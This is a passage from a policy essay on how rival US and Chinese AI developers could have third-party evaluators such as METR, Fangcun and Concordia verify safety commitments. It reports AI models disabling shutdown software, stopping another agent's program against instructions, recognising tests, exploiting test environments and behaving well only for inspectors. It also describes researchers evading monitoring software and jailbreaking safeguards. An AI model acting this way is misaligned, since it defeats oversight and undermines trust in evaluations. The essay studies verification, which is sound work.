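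Leaving verification to states is difficult because they have not built the means to do it. IFP's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Belfield thinks institutions of the kind he proposes may take years or decades to build, and his plan puts trial inspections of data centres last. Devices inside or attached to AI chips might one day show how a data centre uses the chips without exposing its models, but nobody has shown that such devices could withstand tampering by a state. That leaves interviews, whistleblowers and visits to data centres, which Scher and Thiergart believe inspectors could start immediately if they had access. In the near term, then, a state inspectorate would rely mostly on asking questions and looking at records, which a nonprofit can do too.

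A nonprofit would also face a weaker opponent if the promise were only between companies. Scher and Thiergart studied cheating by powerful states and list less capable adversaries as a subject for later work. A company acting alone has no secret police to watch its engineers and no army bases in which to hide a data centre, and it has to explain large purchases of chips and electricity to its accountants. This reasoning holds only if the company is acting alone. An American reader may doubt that any leading Chinese developer could do so, and a Chinese reader may have the same doubt about a company that works for the American military.

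How hard a promise is to verify depends partly on what it requires, because a developer has little reason to spend billions of dollars breaking a commitment that costs little to keep. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can skip or simplify some of their four checks when a claim is narrow. If a developer promises only that an outsider will review each model before its public release, the attestor can start from the models on sale and ask for the review of each one, without searching the country for hidden chips. But this promise doesn't cover models used secretly inside the company, which may be the ones a rival fears most.

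A developer could cheat even on the biological weapons promise. Baker and colleagues point out that it might recognise an inspector's questions, or the network address they came from, and have its model behave well only for the inspector. An evaluator could make this harder, probably without a spy agency's help, by buying access through ordinary customer accounts and varying its questions.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' statement and commented that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate even before the US government gets involved. Early agreements between companies would offer little protection against a state that meant to cheat, but inspectors would learn from them which records they need and which questions engineers refuse to answer.

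If governments take over verification, they will probably need outside help. IFP wants CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, to have at least $84 million a year, to place staff inside frontier companies and to organise a group of third-party evaluators. It names METR and Apollo Research as sources of expert advice. It also proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with test hardware that nonprofits could use. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so access to the hardware alone would help a small organisation.

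The nonprofit could then become a contractor to a state-backed body. The two governments would guarantee its staff entry and decide what happens after a violation, while the staff would read the records and interview the engineers. Intelligence agencies could tell these inspectors where to look, much as national agencies have done for the IAEA. The agencies should receive only the agreed conclusion in return, because otherwise a Chinese developer would be right to treat the inspectors as spies.

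Who signs the contract with the evaluator would matter a great deal. IFP concedes that American government involvement in building verification technology could reduce other governments' confidence in it, and the same surely applies to an evaluator paid by CAISI. A joint body funded and supervised by both governments would be a better employer, but it would take longer to create, losing some of the speed that made a nonprofit attractive.

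IFP proposes a competition that could show how often a nonprofit would miss a determined cheat. Teams would run real AI work on small computing clusters, make mock agreements about how to use the clusters, and win prizes either for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. IFP has government institutes and AI companies in mind as competitors, but it leaves room for others. If METR entered as an inspector, the share of cheating teams that it cleared would give both governments a rough measure of how often it gives false assurance. The true rate against a government would probably be higher, because the contest would not reproduce a hidden data centre or a state that threatens its own engineers.

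## The case for one evaluator in each country

Developers would resist inspection by a shared nonprofit just as they would resist inspection by a foreign government, because in both cases the inspectors might answer to someone abroad. Paired evaluators would avoid this problem. A Chinese evaluator would inspect Chinese developers, a Western one would inspect Western developers, and each would tell the other whether its own side had kept its commitments. DeepSeek's list of training runs would stay in China, and Anthropic's would stay in the United States.

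Each government would also have to tolerate less. Chinese officials, for example, would only have to let a Chinese organisation into a Chinese company, and Chinese developers have begun to seek outside checks. In November 2026 Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. However, each side would learn about the other only through an evaluator operating under the other's government. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how well each evaluator can check its partner's work.

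### Narrower versions of the idea

The full arrangement, with AI developers in two rival countries, is an inference from several narrower ideas. One is what trade officials call mutual recognition, in which a country accepts test results from approved laboratories abroad so that manufacturers don't have to test the same product twice. This works for electrical goods partly because an importer who doubts a result can always buy the product and test it again, but nobody can buy a record of a rival's training runs.

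Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). With one evaluator in each country, each evaluator would instead test the companies on its own side. A company should find this easier to accept than testing by a competitor, but its rival should find the results harder to believe.

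The nearest proposals for the two countries come from researchers and deal mostly with methods. Dong, for example, calls for Chinese and American scientists to work out how checks could protect trade secrets. Some of the people a pair of evaluators would need already know each other. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, is a policy affiliate of GovAI, a Western research institute, and a co-author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), published in Oxford. Plueckebaum appears to be a co-founder of Neo Research, an evaluator in Singapore. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation from Concordia visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and discuss international cooperation on AI risks.

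These contacts fall far short of inspection, but people who have written papers together could probably agree on a test faster than two ministries could. The ministries may also lack the staff to run one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Paired evaluators could test the models and propose thresholds, though only the governments could authorise officials to act on the results.

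### The evaluators on the Chinese side

Fangcun AI, in Beijing, has published the clearest example of a Chinese group criticising a Chinese model in public. It ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, Reuters reported. Fangcun tested whether the model would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. It used DeepSeek's public interface between October 4 and October 25, 2026. DeepSeek released the model only on October 17, so the earliest tests presumably covered the older DeepSeek models that Fangcun used for comparison.

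The new model did better than its predecessors in several scenarios, including some involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. With explicit instructions to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

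Fangcun said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or non-public access. It also warned that the model often appeared to recognise when it was being tested, so its behaviour in normal use may differ. The study is good evidence that a Beijing group can publish unwelcome findings about a famous Chinese company, but it provides little evidence about whether the group could get into that company and read its records.

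Concordia AI has also worked for a developer. Its paid assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro included two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI found that the DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models in all five areas it tested. But the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards.

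Concordia also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which applies benchmarks and simulated attacks to models from many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It launched a second version in Shanghai on July 19, 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, safeguards against misuse had improved by the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The platform's breadth matters more for a pair of evaluators than any single index, because a Chinese organisation already measures American and Chinese models on the same scale.

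Neo Research is based in Singapore, outside both countries. In June 2026 its founders published a study of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They ran a test developed by Anthropic, in which a model faces fictional threats to its goals or its continued operation, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent.

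That result is a problem for paired evaluators. If the Chinese and American evaluators both run a well-known test and the model recognises it both times, they will get the same reassuring answer. Their agreement will look like confirmation, even though their errors aren't independent.

Less is known about who funds these groups than about where they work. DeepSeek paid for Concordia's assessment, and Concordia also offers consulting, but these facts don't show who pays for its monitoring platform. Fangcun has said that DeepSeek did not fund its October study but, in the Reuters account, did not name its funders. Neo Research's backers are also unclear. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that broad donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent safety researchers in China. A Western evaluator would have to ask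 its partner for a full list of funders before relying on the partner's results, and should expect the same request in return.

### What the two evaluators would have to agree on

The biological weapons promise is again the easier place to start. The two evaluators would first need common tests, because small changes in a test can greatly change the result, as when Fangcun's fell from 39 to 2 percent. Concordia's figure for V4 Pro without added guardrails, 40 percent, is close to Fangcun's 39, but this may be a coincidence because the two figures came from different models under different conditions.

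Government evaluation institutes have already described much of what a common method would involve. In July 2026 a group of them, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but nothing in the guide would stop a Chinese evaluator from following it.

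The network advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria, but allows them to adapt their prompts when the aim is to find out the most each model can do. They should label each version of a test so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it. The network also regards preregistration as good practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start on the model. If both evaluators in a pair had approved the plan in advance, neither could quietly drop the tests on which its own country's model did badly.

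However, the guide deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how AI agents perform and how models tend to behave, both of which Fangcun ran. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, which the biological weapons promise would require. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including an example protocol by METR. The two evaluators would have to write the missing parts themselves.

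The evaluators would also have to keep the questions secret from developers, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass. The network recommends private questions for a similar reason. But with shared tests, each evaluator holds the questions its partner will use and could give them to developers at home. Each evaluator could limit the damage by keeping a private reserve of questions on the same subject. If a model did much better on the shared set than on the partner's reserve, a leak would be one obvious explanation.

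Next, the evaluators would need to exchange raw results. An average score doesn't show whether a model refused a dangerous request or was unable to answer it. The network tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, hosting company, test code and settings. A partner with these logs could look for signs that the model had recognised the test, though the network warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The partner could also find shortcuts like those Concordia saw in V4 Pro, which sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

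Logs from a public interface contain few trade secrets, but logs about biological weapons could contain dangerous instructions, so the evaluators would need a secure way to share them. Sharing raw results is much harder for the promise to have every large training run reviewed, because those results are the computing records that the developer wants to keep from its rival. The Chinese evaluator could send its American partner a conclusion and perhaps a description of its method, but the partner would have to trust it about the rest.

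A right to repeat the other's tests would make cheating riskier. Suppose the Chinese evaluator ran 34 tests, as Fangcun did, and falsified four of the results. If its American partner repeated five tests at random, the chance that it would pick at least one of the false ones is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{29}{4}}{\binom{34}{4}} \approx 0.49$$

The fraction is the chance that all four false results are among the 29 tests the partner doesn't repeat. With ten repeats, the chance of including at least one false result rises to about 0.77. The partner wouldn't need to repeat every test to make falsification too risky to be worthwhile, provided that a repeat reliably exposes a false result.

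At present this right would favour the Americans. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American evaluator can test them without the developer's consent, as METR has done, and without added guardrails. A Chinese evaluator can pay to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't remove OpenAI's safeguards or be certain which version it is testing. The two sides could correct this with a clause requiring American companies to offer the Chinese evaluator a version without guardrails for an agreed set of tests, though the companies would probably dislike it.

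Finally, the pair would need a rule for disagreement. Some differences are just noise. If each evaluator gave a model 100 chances to disable its shutdown software, and the true rate was 39 percent, their results would differ by up to about 14 percentage points in 95 percent of cases:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.39 \times 0.61}{100}} \approx 0.135$$

With 1,000 trials each, the range shrinks to about 4 points. The evaluators should fix the number of trials and the largest acceptable gap before either sees a result. If the gap is larger, they could rerun the test together on one copy of the model, since the network warns that a model's capabilities may vary with the company hosting it. If that failed, a third evaluator could run the test. Singapore would be a natural place to look for one because it belongs to the network and has both Neo Research and an office of Concordia, although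 Concordia's work for DeepSeek would make it a less suitable referee. Both evaluators would publish their conclusions after a fixed period, whether or not they agreed, so that neither could bury a bad result by prolonging the argument.

### A trial on DeepSeek's own policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that would test a pair of evaluators more realistically than either invented promise. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

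DeepSeek can release a model under standard procedures if it is weaker than the best open model in a given area. If the model matches or beats the best open one, DeepSeek must analyse it against a set of red lines, reduce the risks, and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members before releasing the weights. If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds. Before any open-weight release, DeepSeek will also retest the model without its external guardrails.

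The two evaluators could divide this work. The leading closed models in the comparison are likely to be American, so an American evaluator would be well placed to repeat it and say whether DeepSeek had put its model in the right class. It could do this from outside DeepSeek, at least once the model was public. The Chinese evaluator would work inside the company to check that the tests without guardrails took place before the release, that the committee gave its approval, and that the document on the safety margin exists and supports the decision.

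That last check would require much judgement, because DeepSeek relies on experts' opinions instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses. Concordia would also be an awkward choice, because the policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It would be checking compliance with rules it had helped to draft, for a company that had recently paid it. Fangcun looks like a better candidate, if it can show where its money comes from.

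The policy could also make the pair's work harder. DeepSeek may now keep its most capable models on its own servers. If it does, an American evaluator could no longer download them and run its own tests, and would depend more on its Chinese partner to test the models that matter most.

### Would either side believe the other's evaluator?

Many Americans would not believe a Beijing evaluator. Before a Trump–Xi summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Someone who accepts that view is unlikely to trust an organisation that the Chinese government can close. Even honest staff could find a hidden training run, write an accurate report and then be ordered not to send it.

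Some evidence supports this worry. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that DeepSeek evaluated frontier risks internally and kept the results private. They link such secrecy to the caution of the authorities in Beijing, which fits with how rarely Chinese developers publish safety results.

Chinese and American evaluators have so far reached similar conclusions where both have run tests. The American research group FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* that a single fixed piece of text could get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards on many different requests. The Chinese evaluator Concordia later tested a newer version and found it much improved, but still warned that skilled attackers could get around its safeguards. Hong reported for Digital Today that the American government's CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about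 eight months behind the best models. Concordia likewise placed its dangerous capabilities below those of the leading models.

This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how honestly an evaluator would report on a secret inspection. Anyone could download V4 Pro and test it, so a Chinese evaluator that had hidden the model's flaws would soon have been caught. If the same evaluator left a training run out of its report on a secret inspection, nobody abroad could detect the omission.

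A Chinese developer has much the same reasons to doubt an evaluator in California, and METR's ties to Anthropic and to an American government agency would add to those doubts. If METR discovered that an American developer had broken its promise while doing secret work for the military, officials might press it to keep quiet on grounds of national security, and the Chinese developer could not tell whether they had. METR has a longer public record than Fangcun, and American journalists would be freer to expose a cover-up, but a Chinese company deciding whether to give up a large training run may not give these advantages much weight.

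What an evaluator reports about its own country's companies is most credible when it is bad news. In the first example, a reported breach lowered belief in compliance to 0.20 for a reader who put the chance of false assurance at 70 percent. That assumed a bad report for 5 percent of innocent companies, but an evaluator would presumably be more careful before accusing a company at home. If only 1 percent of innocent companies got a bad report, and everything else stayed the same, a reported breach would give

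$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{reported breach}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.006}{0.126} \approx 0.05$$

A good report from the same evaluator would raise belief only to about 0.68. Paired evaluators would therefore be fairly convincing when they reported a breach but much less convincing when they reported compliance, which is the report a developer needs before it holds back its own training run.

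Suspicion could also make both evaluators less honest. If METR believed that its Chinese partner was clearing every Chinese developer, it would be under pressure to stop reporting small breaches by American developers, since honest reporting would hurt only the American side. The Chinese evaluator could reason the same way. The right to repeat tests would slow this decline for published models but not for training records.

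As a partial remedy, each evaluator could send an observer to the other's inspections. An American observer at DeepSeek could see whether the Chinese team asked for the right computing records and received them, but would not read the records. A Chinese observer would do the same at Anthropic. This would make an obvious whitewash harder, although an observer who can't read the records could still miss a forged one. Because the observers would be foreigners on the developers' premises, the two evaluators would also need some of the same permission from both governments as a shared evaluator.

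## What access agreements let an evaluator see and say

An attestor is limited by which records it can get and what it is allowed to report. A regulator can demand records from a company in its own country, but a nonprofit can get them only by contract. People who favour a shared nonprofit expect a good contract to work nearly as well as legal powers. Those who would leave verification to states expect that a developer with something to hide will never sign such a contract, or will end it in time. The best evidence so far on who is right comes from METR's dealings with American developers, especially with Anthropic in 2026.

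### Testing from outside

An evaluator that does only outside testing has no agreement with the developer. METR ran its three tests of DeepSeek and Alibaba models this way. It has also measured the "time horizon" of several Chinese models, which is its best-known metric. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with about 30 minutes for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released a month later. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached about 58 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached nearly three hours.

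Those models are old now, but an American developer could still learn from an outside test roughly how far behind a Chinese model is. The test wouldn't show how the Chinese company trained the model or whether the company has a better one it hasn't released.

Outside testing works much better for the biological weapons promise, although a result may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to retest them.

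### Early access, documents and short visits

Developers have granted METR several kinds of access short of embedding. One is testing before release, which METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If two rivals promised only that an outsider would test each model before public release, METR could vouch for this firsthand because it would have run the tests itself. It would still know little about the start of the training run, which may have been months earlier.

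An evaluator can also review a developer's own account of its risks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. But METR acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A company that doubts its rival's promise worries that the rival is such a developer.

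In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also relied on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A reviewer can show that a document's argument fails, but will struggle to discover a training run that no document mentions.

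A short visit lets the evaluator see how things work in practice. The METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitoring software did so during a three-week stay. In October, METR published the results of a similar visit to OpenAI, where an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Documents alone would probably not have revealed them. However, each visit covered a single subject, and neither team was looking for undeclared training.

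### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which give a rough idea of how much a rival could infer from each depth of access. The table applies them to the promise that an outsider will review every training run above a set size.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they could establish about the promise | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
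| AAL-1, limited assurance | Largely the company's own statements | The papers for the declared runs have no glaring gaps | Any undisclosed run, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Mainly evidence they gather themselves | The company followed its review procedure in the cases they sampled | Undisclosed runs, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Full access to company information, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed run exceeded the threshold, if the accounting of computing power is adequate | Collusion among several parties, or tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
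| AAL-4, very high assurance | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | The company carried out no hidden runs, even relatively small ones | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

An auditor could confirm that a list of training runs is complete only at AAL-3 or above. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for that level, "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which is almost the statement two rivals would want. Compute accounting means tracking what a company used its computing power for, so that a hidden run shows up as a gap in the records.

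Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and an evaluator examines 90 days of use, or 9 million chip-days. The declared work accounts for 8.1 million, and repairs and idle time plausibly for another 0.6 million. That leaves 300,000 chip-days unexplained, enough to run 10,000 chips for a month. If each chip does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the missing time could have held a training run of

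$$300{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 10^{25}$$

operations, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, an evaluator who could account for almost 97 percent of the computing power still couldn't rule out a breach. It would have to find out whether the remainder was one large run or thousands of small jobs, and for that it needs detailed logs that the company couldn't easily have altered. Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting technically hard to do well, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust.

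Brundage and colleagues also think that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They introduce AAL-4 partly for verification between the United States and China, and say it would probably require government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. This is a concession to those who would leave the job to states, particularly since METR staff are among the paper's co-authors. In January 2026 they guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

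Cost would not be the main obstacle, because a developer that can afford a frontier training run can afford an audit at any level. Loose estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. A developer may be far less willing to give outsiders full access to its records than to pay for an audit.

Less demanding promises need less assurance. An AAL-1 audit can already detect dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, which covers much of the biological weapons promise. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level.

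### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR is therefore not the only evaluator with an inside view of Anthropic, and one of the others is a large commercial firm.

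Accounts of how long METR has been inside Anthropic differ because they refer to different pieces of work. The three-week attack on the monitoring software was over by the end of March. The assessment METR published in November ran from August 12 to October 29, a little over eleven weeks, and took about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. The access Anthropic announced in October is meant to be permanent. More than nine of the assessment's eleven weeks came before that announcement, so the November findings are an imperfect guide to what the permanent team will see.

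METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most employees. An outsider who knows only the public release dates can't tell whether a company has been using a better model internally for months.

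METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

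METR also compared Anthropic's private and public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

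In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But it disagreed about the company's own early warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed. The access agreement thus allowed an evaluator working from a company's private papers to publicly question whether the company had crossed its own threshold, which is close to an attestor's job.

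METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. This was the part of the assessment most relevant to a promise about training runs. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not necessarily have exposed a hidden run, but METR would have had to learn in some detail where the computing power went. Anthropic may well have had an innocent reason, such as the work needed to produce the figures, but a Chinese developer waiting for a report on Anthropic's training runs would have no way to know whether it did.

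### What METR could publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report six months earlier, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

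EconoTimes describes a narrower redaction right for the embedded team, covering only predefined categories of sensitive information. The November assessment evidently used the broader terms, since METR wrote of "any non-public information". The narrower terms may restrict Anthropic less than they appear to, because Anthropic still decides whether something falls into a category.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among what METR saw but could not describe. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

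METR wrote that Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That aim is reasonable, but it creates the hardest problem for anyone who wants METR to serve as an attestor, because an attestor's findings are meant for other developers. A policymaker in Washington who wanted to see more of the evidence might one day get it in confidence, but DeepSeek could not, because it is one of the companies Anthropic wants to keep the evidence from. A friendlier contract would not change this, since a rival that could safely see the evidence would have little need for an attestor.

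Missing evidence matters less when the question is precise. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up mixes benchmark trends, interviews and judgment, and a reader who can't see them has little basis for choosing twofold over 1.3-fold. Whether a reviewer finished before a training run began, however, is a yes-or-no question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is getting ahead of the science, since AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She is right about most of what companies publish on safety. Two rivals could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing promises that an evaluator can confirm or deny with a simple yes or no.

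### One report under three redaction rules

Take the Chinese developer that starts with a 0.6 belief that an American company is having its large training runs reviewed, as it promised. As in the first calculation, an honest company gets a good report 95 percent of the time, and an evaluator misses a cheating company's hidden run 30 percent of the time. Now suppose the company has a very broad right to redact. Whenever the evaluator finds the hidden run, the company redacts it as non-public information, and the published text is a good report on the remaining runs.

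If the contract allowed no redaction, the company could not do this, and a good report would raise the Chinese developer's belief to 0.83, as before. If it allowed redaction without any notice to readers, every cheating company would get a good report, and belief after one would be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{0.57}{0.97} \approx 0.59$$

The developer would have learned almost nothing from the other company passing the inspection. Its belief that the company is honest would fall slightly, because honest companies occasionally fail through lost records and cheating ones never do.

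Under disclosed redaction, the evaluator adds a notice whenever the company has removed something important. Honest companies have secrets too, so suppose that half of their good reports carry a notice. The same goes for cheating companies whose hidden run the evaluator missed. A cheating company whose run the evaluator found always gets a notice. An honest company then receives a good report with a notice 47.5 percent of the time, and a cheating one 70 + 15 = 85 percent of the time. After such a report, the Chinese developer's belief is

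$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.475}{0.6 \times 0.475 + 0.4 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.285}{0.625} \approx 0.46$$

| Redaction rule | What the reader receives | Belief in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No redaction | Good report | 0.83 |
| Redaction with a notice | Good report, no notice | 0.83 |
| Redaction with a notice | Good report and a notice | 0.46 |
| Redaction without a notice | Good report | 0.59 |

METR's right to disclose redactions is therefore very useful, but how useful depends on how often honest companies redact. If 90 percent of their good reports carried a notice instead of half, a notice would lower belief only to about 0.57, and almost every report would carry one. The more an honest company removes to protect its trade secrets, the harder it is to tell a cheating company from an honest one. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic has made heavy redaction look normal by removing most of the best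 evidence.

The example is harsher than METR's real agreement in that it lets the company strike out the breach itself, whereas METR kept control of its conclusions. If Anthropic can remove the reasons for a verdict but never the verdict, a reader who trusts METR is back at 0.83 even with all the evidence removed. The two rivals should write this protection into their contracts explicitly, because a company could otherwise strike out a secret training run as non-public information. For each commitment, the evaluator could have an absolute right to publish one of three answers: kept, broken, or unable to tell. The third answer would stop a company from getting a good report by blocking the inspection.

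### Why developers want limits

Anthropic says it withholds some information relevant to its safety work because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the November redactions in a post on X. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks AI companies are already racing too fast, since publishing the methods behind a twofold speed-up would probably speed up everyone else.

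Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law also restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They add that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information passing between them. That worry would be far greater if the same six people evaluated Anthropic in the spring and DeepSeek in the autumn. Even without copying a document, an evaluator who knew which approach had failed at Anthropic could reveal this to DeepSeek through her questions.

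Evaluators can be hacked as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR uses six levels of confidentiality for its secrets (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions seem sensible against gossip and ordinary thieves, but are probably not enough against an intelligence service.

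These are good reasons to keep secrets out of a published report, but weaker reasons to keep them from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to show an evaluator more with less risk. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", people who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that runs a test inside a sealed part of a chip, so the evaluator doesn't see the model and the company doesn't see the test. So far they have used it only on small systems that no customer relies on.

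The developers' reasons also do not require the company to have the final say on its own redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3 an oversight body receive the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. If an American and a Chinese developer each named a reader, as would be natural, Anthropic would presumably refuse to show the Chinese nominee the passages it had removed to keep them from China. Both sides might accept a referee from a third country who was allowed to say only whether the missing passages affected the verdict.

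### Access at the developer's discretion

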